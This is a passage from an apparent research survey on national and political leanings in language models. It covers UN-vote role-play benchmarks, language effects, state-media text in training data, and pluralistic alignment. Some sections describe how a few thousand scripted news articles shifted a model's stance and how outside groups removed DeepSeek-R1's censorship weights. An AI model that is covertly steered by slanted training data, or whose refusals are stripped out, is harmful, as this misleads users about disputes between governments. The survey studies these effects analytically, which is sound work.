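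Models also did no better at playing their developer's home state. All five Chinese models in the comparison scored higher as the United States than as China, and GPT-5 played China better than any of them. Nangia and colleagues compare each model's home score with its own scores for other countries. This puts Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, because almost every strong model scores lower as China than as the United States. But allowing for that doesn't reveal a home advantage. GPT-5 scored 0.09 lower as China than as the United States, while the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Kimi scored 0.14 and 0.15 lower.

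Many of these votes are famous, and accounts of them are probably in the training text, so a good score may reflect memory more than an understanding of policy. Memory is enough for someone who wants to know what a government's position was, but a fair test of whether a model can predict future votes would have to use only drafts from after its training ended.

Assigning a role doesn't remove the effect of language. When asked to vote as the United States, the basic version of Kimi K2 scored 0.58 in English but 0.27 in Russian, where it didn't correctly predict any of the American no votes. DeepSeek V3.2 varied less, scoring between 0.54 and 0.62 in all four languages tested. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that assigning a model a political identity changed the size of the differences between languages on political questionnaires.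 The effect of language in one role may therefore not hold in another, or without a role.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, the Security Council benchmark whose voting results appear above, has three tasks besides voting. In one, the model takes the role of the country drafting a resolution and picks its co-sponsor from a list. This tests whether the model knows which countries work together, which may not be clear from their votes alone. GPT-4o chose correctly 73% of the time from two candidates and 46% from five, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing.

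Another task is to predict whether the Council will adopt a draft, which requires foreseeing vetoes. About 95% of the drafts passed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was probably 0.82, while always giving the same answer would score 0.5.

The remaining task is to write a country's statement after the vote. The benchmark scores each statement by how close its meaning is to that of the real speech, and a small Qwen model (0.623) did as well as GPT-4o (0.619). Since diplomatic speeches on one subject resemble each other, this score may reflect style and topic more than knowledge of a government's reasons. A better test would check whether the statement gives the objections the delegate raised.

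### Asking for a neutral answer

When Salnikov and colleagues tested models on rival historical accounts, simply asking them to be unbiased had almost no effect. In Bladon's test, a Qwen model still showed a pro-China preference when given such an instruction.

A neutral role sometimes changes the answer a great deal, but not in a consistent direction. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other developers had adapted from it on ten disputed claims about Ukraine. One prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments for each side without artificially balancing them, and give each side a probability. The other asked casually for about three sentences on each side and a probability for each.

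When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or one people with Russians, Gemma gave the "distinct nation" position 75% in the casual format but only 35% when answering as a neutral historian. The historian answer, which was longer, listed seven arguments for a distinct nation and six against, and concluded that the evidence for a distinct nation was much stronger, yet it still gave the lower probability. A researcher who recorded only the number would have come away with the opposite impression from someone who read the text.

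That was an extreme case. Across all ten claims in Russian, the neutral historian prompt moved Gemma from about 6 points above the four models' average to 1 point above it. It moved MamayLM, a Bulgarian institute's model for Ukrainian users, from about the average to 8.5 points above it, towards the Ukrainian position. The two prompts differ in length and task as well as role, so we can't tell from the study whether the word "neutral" caused any of these shifts. Repeating each question five times added no evidence, because the researchers had turned off the models' randomness and every repetition gave the same probability.

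The language of a request can also change what a model presents as neutral. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration, gender and climate change, in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. They then used a simple program, trained to tell the two sides apart, to place the neutral passages on a scale between them.

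The wording of the request mattered most. About 88% of the variation was among passages on the same topic, from the same model and in the same language, and it remained when the researchers turned off the models' randomness. Language accounted for about 7% of all the variation, and the choice of model for between 1 and 2%. The pattern was broadly the same across models, so switching to another developer's chatbot would not remove it.

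The scoring complicates this result because each neutral passage is measured against the arguments that the same model wrote in the same language. If a model wrote a milder case against immigration in Arabic than in English, its neutral passage could appear to move even if its content were identical. Amayuelas and colleagues also used a single translation of each prompt, so they can't fully separate the effect of the language from that of the wording. The topics are mostly domestic, so the size of the effect on disputes between states is unknown.

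The same study suggests that asking for each side's case separately is a more promising instruction. Models wrote arguments for and against the same position, and a judge model rated 14.5% of the pairs as giving one side more help. With other judges the share was as low as 3%. These uneven pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change.

If that carries over to international disputes, "set out Argentina's case on the Falkland Islands, then Britain's" should work better than "be neutral about the Falkland Islands", because it tells the model what to write. But the user has to know who the parties are. Someone who asks about American rules on online gambling without having heard of Antigua's complaint won't know to ask for Antigua's case.

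### A position on request or a different default?

How well a model plays a role or knows a government's position shows little about its default. GPT-5 played the United States and Russia about equally well, but its answers without a role resembled neither country's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) calls answers given in a role "role-conditioned" and distinguishes them from commitments that a model has in every context. A developer therefore can't answer a complaint about its model's default by showing that the model states China's position accurately on request.

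The language of a question can change the answer, as a role or an instruction can, but the answer is still a default. A Ukrainian who asks about the war in Ukrainian has assigned the model no role, and neither has a Russian speaker who gets a somewhat different answer. A model therefore has at least one default for each language, and the Assembly voting results cover only the English one. Anyone who wants to know what answers Brazilians or Egyptians get from a model should test it in Portuguese or Arabic, using translations that a native speaker has checked.

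In practice, users may mistake an assigned role for the model's default. If a foreign ministry sets up a public chatbot with a hidden instruction to explain world affairs from the government's point of view, a citizen using it sees what looks like the model's own answer. A researcher with access to the underlying model can check by asking the same questions in a new conversation without the instruction. If the answers return to what they were before, the instruction changed only that service, not the model's default. Changing the default for everyone who uses the model takes further training.

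## Does the lean come from the training text or from post-training, and can further training shift it?

Two studies from May 2026 trace models' national leanings to different stages of training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues point to the pretraining text, part of which comes from governments that control their media. Bladon and Bent point to post-training, because they found almost no lean in most base models, which have only been through pretraining, and clear leans in several of the assistants made from them. Both explanations can be right, because the studies measured different things. Some of Bladon and Bent's figures also fit a small influence from the pretraining text.

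### How much state-written text is in the training data?

Chinese newspapers sometimes print nearly the same article because the Communist Party's Publicity Department has sent them a script. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the combined set "state-coordinated". Then they looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

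About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, while pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate therefore understates how common matching text is in political material.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking a list of official websites.

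The same point explains the much lower count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), which included only pages from state media's own websites. These made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb, another open collection. That is also roughly 12% of 1.64%, though the close agreement is partly luck, since the two studies used different collections and lists of sites.

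State media take up far more of the web in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of FineWeb's pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian. The count includes independent public broadcasters, so a high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, independent outlets account for the entire 7.7% share. Some state outlets also belong to a government outside the country where the language is spoken. Since 2025, the database behind the count has listed the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as state-controlled.

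State media made up only 0.19% of English pages by 2025. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of those state-media pages in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

The most common comparison in this debate is somewhat exaggerated. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares state media wording found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

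### Have commercial models learned it?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what their models had memorised. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it continued with something close to the real ending. The five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 3, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as often as they completed the phrases from other web pages.

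Because official language is full of stock phrases, the researchers checked whether a model could have guessed the endings. They counted the different endings each opening had in a large sample of web pages. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state-coordinated phrases should have been harder to guess.

*Memorization Evidence* reports the team's repeat of the test on 2026 models, which found higher completion rates in newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The size of the increase is uncertain because the new models could write longer answers, a match anywhere in the answer counted, and the prompt told them to continue the text without comment. These changes matter less when comparing the two kinds of phrase within one model, and in those comparisons the models still completed the state-coordinated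 phrases more often.

### Does such text change the answers?

A model that has memorised a phrase won't necessarily express the same view in its answers. To test whether training text affects answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages.

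Every copy, including one with no added Chinese text, then went through the same short post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions and answers. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the copy with no added text.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of Chinese text moved the answers in this direction, but scripted news moved them most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy with no added text and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

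The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and many tiny changes could produce it. Rating each answer on its own showed the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. A bigger limitation is that the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to affect a model more. The experiment therefore shows that scripted news can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted commercial ones.

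The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which both share characters with Chinese, with more spillover into Japanese than Korean. If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. To test this on GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared its answers to the same questions asked in both languages, translated so that they couldn't tell which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries.

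Larger models showed a wider gap. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3 each judged their own answers, they rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 84.0% and 88.2% of comparisons, respectively. The result also held for 952 questions that real people had typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

### Patriotism or press control?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even when no official has told them what to write. To separate this from the effect of state control, Waight and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 37 countries. Each country is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so its media probably supply much of the political text in that language.

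The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the local-language answers about its government were compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so. Ordinary patriotism doesn't explain this pattern, because it should also make Danish answers about Denmark's government more favourable than English ones.

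Weak language skills are less of a concern here than in the 112-language study of the war in Ukraine, because the researchers excluded countries whose languages GPT-4o translated poorly. The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which are in the lowest category of press freedom. Countries with a free press also tend to be wealthier and more democratic, which could itself affect what people write about their governments.

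The pattern appears in newer models too. *Cross-National Audit*, the team's rerun, covers 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and Good Authority charts the same relationship for GPT-5.5. Unlike the original study, the rerun left out every question a model refused to answer in either language. That removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek probably refused the most sensitive questions, so its result may reflect only its answers to less sensitive ones.

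### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent kept the pretraining text fixed by comparing seven base models, each with the assistant its developer built from it through post-training. Three of the pairs came from Western companies (Meta, Google and France's Mistral) and four from Chinese ones. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

The test presents a dispute between two countries and asks which one acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, killing the crew. One government calls the incursion a navigation error, and the other calls it deliberate. The researchers filled in the names from a set of eight countries, which gives 28 pairs. They measured the probability the model gave each country as its answer, then swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results.

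The score is in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A score of 0 means both answers are equally likely. A score of +1 in China's favour means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the model picks China, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

A *coherence filter* removed scenarios that drew inconsistent answers. The researchers asked about each scenario twice, once asking which country acted more justifiably and once asking which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second. If it picks China both times, it may be reacting to a word or to the position of the name. The filter kept a scenario only if the answer switched in at least 70% of the combinations of 14 models and three languages (English, French and Chinese).

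Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed the filter. It doesn't favour any country, since a model that always preferred France would pass it as well. But it selects the scenarios that drew the most consistent preferences, so the leans may look larger than they would across all 79. A looser cutoff of 50% let in 75 scenarios and didn't change the direction of the results.

These are the English scores for the Chinese companies' models. The last column comes from a check in which the assistant explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing.

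| Model | Base model | Assistant | Shift | Assistant, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

Post-training moved Qwen from slightly against China to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It moved all three Western models against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, and Yi was the exception. A fair coin tossed seven times lands on the same side at least six times with probability 0.125, which is the study's p-value. A test that also accounts for the sizes of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. Seven models are too few for either p-value to be strong evidence.

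The pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems for the idea, associated with Buyl and colleagues, that models reflect their creators' ideology. Among the Chinese assistants, only Qwen clearly favoured China. The Western assistants' shifts count as matching the developer's side because they went against China, but a shift against China needn't favour the developer's own country. The Western assistants preferred China's opponent least when it was the United States, and more strongly when it was Indonesia, Canada or Australia. Mistral's assistant disfavoured its own country, France, in English (−1.46) and favoured it only in French (+0.45).

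### How firm is Qwen's preference?

To test whether Qwen favours China because of particular claims about China's disputes in its training text, Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, a Chinese-sounding name (+0.88), and least favoured Bretherland, an English-sounding one (−1.03). Mistral's assistant had the opposite preference.

This makes it unlikely that Qwen was only repeating what it had learned about specific incidents. It doesn't rule out an association with China itself, since a model could easily connect a Chinese-sounding name with China, and Zhaodong is a real city in northeastern China.

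Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, regardless of the countries involved, removed only part of the preference. Its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 (odds of about 22 to 1) to +1.37 (about 4 to 1). On the "less justifiably" question, its score went from −3.11 to −1.99, which still meant odds of about 7 to 1 that Qwen would blame the other country.

Asking for an explanation weakened Qwen's preference for China more. After writing a sentence or two, Qwen still favored China by average odds of about 2.3 to 1, but in 60 written answers it chose China only slightly more often than China's opponent. The strong lean therefore appears when Qwen has to answer at once, and people rarely use a chatbot that way. When asked to explain, GLM went from nearly neutral to strongly against China.

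The test leaves out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, the subjects on which Chinese companies' models differ most from others, so it can't show where DeepSeek's official answers on such subjects come from. Among the subjects it covers, Qwen's preference was no stronger on sensitive ones such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes than on routine ones such as fishing boundaries and trade.

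### Can the test detect a lean in a base model?

A base model might answer a multiple-choice question in the right format but choose almost at random, so its score would be near zero whatever its pretraining text contained. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may reveal an existing preference instead of creating one.

The researchers checked how much probability each model gave to the two permitted answers. Six of the seven base models gave them at least 99%. Mistral's base model gave them only 0.04%, so its score is close to meaningless. But even a high figure shows only that a model follows the format, since a model that ignored the scenario entirely could also reach 99%.

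Another study, *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ju and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this problem affects some base models but not others. For each question, models chose between two answers, a statement from a country's media and a reversed version of it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B picked the original statement about half the time for all five countries tested, as random guessing would. Meta's post-trained version picked it about 90% of the time. A two-option test would probably find no national lean in that base model even if it had one.

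The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the same model that Bladon and Bent tested, did much better, picking the original statement 81% to 87% of the time when that statement gave the outlet's own view. The model can evidently use the content of a two-option question, so its near-zero score on China is more likely to reflect a real lack of preference.

Simple amplification doesn't explain Qwen's result either. If post-training had only made existing preferences easier to detect, Qwen's base score of −0.15 for China should have become about −1.2, because the gaps between its scores for different countries grew about eightfold. Instead it rose to +2.91. Amplification does fit the Western models, which started slightly against China and ended further against it.

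### Do the two findings conflict?

In the Llama experiment, Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining text and gave every copy the same post-training, so any difference between copies had to come from the text. Bladon and Bent compared the stages of each developer's own process, so they couldn't tell how different text would have changed a model. Each design can show that one stage affects the lean, but not that the other stage has no effect.

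The two studies also measured different kinds of favour. The first compared how flattering a model's descriptions of a government were in different languages, and the second measured which of two countries a model favoured in a dispute. A model could praise China's institutions when asked in Chinese and still blame China for a collision at sea. Neither study tested whether models agree with governments' official positions, so neither explains the votes on UN resolutions.

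Where the two papers overlap, their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bladon and Bent call six of their seven base models near-neutral, but all seven scored below zero on China in English, including the four from Chinese companies. Asking in Chinese moved all seven scores towards China, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If each direction were equally likely and the models were unrelated, all seven would move the same way only one time in 64. This language effect is small, but it exists before post-training, so it must come from pretraining, as Waight and colleagues would expect.

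The style of the Chinese prompts may also have influenced the answers, because the scenarios were machine-translated in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency. The state-media study used short, direct questions instead, so wording could have affected the two Chinese-language results differently.

After post-training, the language effect became erratic. Five of the seven assistants were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but Qwen's score fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese, and Baichuan also moved slightly away from China. Alali and colleagues infer from the strong effect of language on political answers that pretraining data plays a key role. This inference is only partly safe, because post-training can also change the language effect. Switching from English to Chinese moved Mistral's score towards China by 0.60 in the base model and 2.64 in the assistant,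 although Mistral's figures are the least reliable in the study.

The Llama experiment provides direct evidence that the two stages interact. When the researchers translated the post-training instructions into Chinese without changing their content, the scripted news had less effect on the model's later answers. The instructions were general-purpose exercises, so even post-training with no political aim can weaken a lean that came from the training text.

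Comparisons involving DeepSeek suggest that the lean comes from the developer's choices after pretraining. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions about China, whether they asked in English or Chinese. GPT-4o also judged the answers, but a bias towards its own style is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Pretraining text could explain some of the gap, since the two companies presumably chose different data.

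*R1dacted* (2025) comes closer to isolating post-training because it compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built from the same base. The researchers collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors and put them to V3, which censored only about 13%. This overstates the difference between the models, because the questions were chosen for being censored by R1. A set chosen the same way for V3 would have made R1 look better. The result still suggests that DeepSeek's censorship varies greatly between models with largely the same pretraining.

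The evidence so far suggests that pretraining text gives a model a modest lean that depends on the language, and that post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse it. The evidence for reversal comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Qwen, and much larger commercial models may behave differently. Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of post-training is responsible, or whether any company intended the result. A company might accidentally shift its model's view of countries while training it only to be helpful and polite.

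### Training a model towards a country's viewpoint

The scripted-news experiment also shows how little text a deliberate attempt to shift a model's lean might need. The 6,400 training examples supplied at most about 3.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), because the training program used no more than 512 from each. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. Waight and colleagues also reduced the computing needed by using a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged, and by choosing a model that fits on a single data-centre graphics card.

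Answers about China also became more favourable in English, though less so than in Chinese, and answers about other countries changed much less. The favourability scores don't measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

Shi and colleagues tried to move a model towards each of five countries. They used GPT-4 to extract opinion statements from news outlets and write an opposite for each. They then trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. This table gives the share of two-option questions on which the model picked the outlet's own statement.

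| Country | Statements collected | Before training | After training | Meta's own assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26,170 | 0.523 | 0.618 | 0.914 |
| United Kingdom | 2,609 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.913 |
| France | 1,968 | 0.513 | 0.563 | 0.895 |
| United States | 1,892 | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.908 |
| Germany | 1,580 | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.878 |

Training raised every score, most of all for China, which had about 14 times as many statements as the United States. When the model answered in its own words, the gains were also small, between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

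These gains are hard to interpret as national alignment. Meta's ordinary assistant, shown in the last column, had no training towards any of the five countries, yet it scored far higher on all of them. A model can't side with both China and the United States when the two disagree, so a high score probably means mostly that the model can tell a sensible statement from its artificial opposite. Some of the improvement after training may be a gain in that skill.

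The Chinese and American sources are also not comparable. China's statements come from its foreign ministry, the *People's Daily*, Xuexi Qiangguo and the Hong Kong government, so they are close to official positions. The American ones come from CNN and from *New York Times* articles published between 2000 and 2007, which often disagreed with the government of the day. A model trained on the American statements would move towards the views of some American journalists rather than the State Department's.

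Shi and colleagues report average results over three runs but no test of spillover, such as whether training towards China changed the scores for France. There is some reason to expect spillover, because in an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a small amount of ideologically slanted post-training data also shifted a model's positions on other topics. Shi and colleagues' main results also don't include a check on general ability.

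### Training a model away from one

The best-known attempts to remove a national slant involve DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek published the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers, so anyone with enough computing power can change them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that altered R1's behaviour without training a new model from scratch. One group located the weights most closely associated with censorship and removed them. It reported that the altered model answers politically sensitive questions without refusing and largely keeps its benchmark scores.

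That is evidence that outsiders can remove refusals without much reducing a model's measured abilities, but it is weaker evidence that they can remove a lean. A model that used to refuse to discuss Tiananmen might now discuss it and still describe China's government more favourably than other models do. Testing for this would mean comparing R1's answers before and after the change on questions it already answered, such as which side behaved better in a fishing dispute.

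*Six misconceptions about large language models* treats R1's censorship as changeable, but not as a layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model. The Qwen and Llama results fit this view, since post-training greatly changed Qwen's preference and pretraining text still affected Llama's answers after post-training. Outsiders can't make such changes to a model whose weights are secret, and they often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter.

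These experiments either moved a model towards one country's sources or stopped it from refusing. None trained a model to treat governments even-handedly. Adding the other side's material is a doubtful remedy, because a model trained equally on Chinese and American sources could learn to side with whichever country the question's language suggests.

A lean can also return without any training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the search may find state media. To test the effect of this, Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' outlets and asked about the territorial disputes in BorderLines, the set of questions described earlier. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country's media the model was given. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments publish largely for foreign readers.

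## What should a model say when governments disagree?

Developers have to decide what an even-handed answer would look like before they can train a model to treat governments even-handedly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, which would produce quite different chatbots. A model could present every reasonable answer to a question, answer from whatever perspective the user chooses, or give each answer as often as some population gives it. The UN resolution on an arms race in outer space (A/RES/79/21) is a good case for comparing these approaches, because governments split over it and all four models in Chupilkin's voting test supported it.

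### What the vote on space weapons was about

Hardly any government defends an arms race in space, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a general text against one without a vote, according to the First Committee records kept by Reaching Critical Will (2024), a disarmament group. Governments disagree about how to prevent one. *Further practical measures for the prevention of an arms race* (A/RES/79/21, 2024), a resolution Russia submitted, urges the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to start negotiating a binding agreement. It also welcomes a draft treaty that China and Russia introduced in 2008 and updated in 2014.

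The United States has long objected that this draft has no means of verification and wouldn't ban ground-based weapons that can destroy satellites. Britain promotes an alternative that starts from how states behave in space. Its delegate argued that political commitments and binding law can complement each other, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. Here is how A/RES/79/21 and two texts with Western backing fared in late 2024:

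| Text | Yes | No | Abstain | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/RES/79/21 | 128 | 50 | 8 | 50, including the United States |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space | 167 | 4 | 6 | Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| Responsible behaviour in space (committee vote) | 166 | 8 | 5 | The same four, Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua |

The United States, Japan and Argentina proposed the text on weapons of mass destruction, which the Assembly adopted on the same day as Russia's, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The two texts received 128 and 167 yes votes. The UN has 193 members, so at least 102 (128 + 167 − 193) must have voted for both. Supporting A/RES/79/21 therefore doesn't mean that a government or a model has taken Russia's side on space.

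The United States and France also asked for votes on parts of the resolution. The Assembly voted 117 to 51, with 7 abstentions, to keep a paragraph containing the phrase "community of shared future for humankind", which Chinese diplomats promote. Another paragraph, welcoming a working group on a binding treaty, got 103 yes votes, compared with 128 for the whole resolution. The Assembly didn't vote separately on the paragraph welcoming the draft treaty, so the totals don't show how many of those 128 countries support the draft.

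### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. They count it as correct if the evidence is conclusive, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it.

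For A/RES/79/21, an Overton-pluralistic answer would include at least the case for negotiating a binding treaty now, the objections to the Chinese and Russian draft, and the British case for starting with behaviour. It would give reasons as well as votes, because governments on the same side can have different reasons. The voting test couldn't detect this kind of pluralism because it allowed only one-word answers.

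Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by surveying a population, grouping similar responses, and keeping those that enough people consider reasonable. Researchers who wanted governments' answers could start with the explanations that delegates give for their votes.

If a large majority makes an answer correct, as this definition implies, a model could leave out the American objection to the right to food, for example, because nearly every government and large public majorities supported that right. But the objection is a legal and economic argument, and its unpopularity doesn't show that it is wrong. It would be safer to reserve "correct" for claims that evidence can settle.

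Ordinary post-training may already produce some of this behaviour. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that such training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers usually include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible views, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a set of models representing different communities and another model to combine their answers. The single-model method doesn't organise views by country, so a model trained with it could perform well and never mention Antigua's complaint about online gambling.

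### Answering from a chosen perspective

A model is *steerably pluralistic* if it can faithfully answer from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a set of values. Role prompts specify a state's perspective, and the stronger models are fairly good at answering from those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The space vote shows how precise the instruction has to be. Argentina voted yes on the 2021 version, according to the UN General Assembly's *Further practical measures for the prevention of an arms race* (2021), but abstained in committee in 2024, under a new president. "Answer as Argentina" therefore has at least two correct responses, depending on the year. "Answer as an Argentine" is a different request, because Argentines disagree among themselves. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories like this can reduce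 complex views to stereotypes. That fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o matched Finns less well when told to answer as one.

Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of something a developer might rule out. Governments' positions raise harder cases, such as a claimed right to annex a neighbour's territory. A student or diplomat may need an accurate account of that claim, so refusing to state it would do more harm than stating it and clearly attributing it to the government.

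### Matching how a population answers

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population is the states that voted on A/RES/79/21, the model should answer yes in 69% of conversations, no in 27% and abstain in 4%.

Four yeses don't show that the tested models fail this standard. If four independent models each matched the Assembly by answering yes 69% of the time, all four would answer yes about 22% of the time (0.69⁴). Asking one model 20 times would be much more informative, because a model that matched the Assembly would answer yes all 20 times in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

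This standard suits a researcher simulating a population better than someone asking a chatbot a question. About one user in four would get a no and might never learn that most governments had voted yes. Even a researcher simulating the Assembly would need to know which states vote which way, and random answers in the right proportions wouldn't show that.

Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard post-training can reduce distributional pluralism. The harm depends on how the model is used. A company that pilots a survey on a model needs realistic disagreement, but a reader who wants to understand the space vote needs one good account of it.

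### Counting states and counting people

All these methods require a decision about whose views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate question from how a model should respond to disagreement, and distinguishes between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. These are all groups of people. Choosing governments instead changes the result, and so does the way of counting them:

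| What is counted | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| States voting in 2024 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| People living in those states (estimate) | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| States voting in 2021 | 68% | 5% | 26% |

The population row uses 2023 figures and an assumed list of voters. On that list, the 50 noes are the 27 members of the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Norway, Ukraine and 13 small European and Pacific states. Together they have about 1.2 billion people. The abstainers are the eight states that abstained in committee (Argentina, Fiji, Georgia, Liberia, Palau, Panama, Papua New Guinea and Switzerland), with about 80 million people. Everyone else, including people in the seven states that didn't vote, counts as a yes.

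A mistake about a small state's vote wouldn't matter, but if Turkey voted no, the no share would rise to 16%. Readers can check the assumptions against the meeting record (A/79/PV.43), which the UN General Assembly's catalogue lists with the resolution.

Even if a model only presents reasonable answers, which ones it presents depends on whether its developer counts states or people. Suppose the developer includes any position with at least 20% support. It would include the opponents' case if it counted states (27%) but not if it counted people (15%), even though the opponents include three of the Security Council's five permanent members and several major space powers. A support threshold alone is therefore a poor way to choose which governments' arguments to include.

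The choice of year matters too. The Assembly adopted the 2021 version by 114 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The share voting yes had hardly changed by 2024, but many Western countries that had abstained in 2021 voted no. A model trained on the older vote would greatly understate the opposition.

### Whose views should count?

The case for treating states equally is that governments negotiate treaties and have to carry them out. Equal treatment also helps small states such as Antigua and Barbuda, whose complaints a model would almost never mention if it chose by population. But giving each state one vote gives a resident of Antigua and Barbuda about 15,000 times the weight of a resident of India. That imbalance would be indefensible in deciding what is good for humanity. It matters much less in describing what governments think, because then the model is counting governments rather than people.

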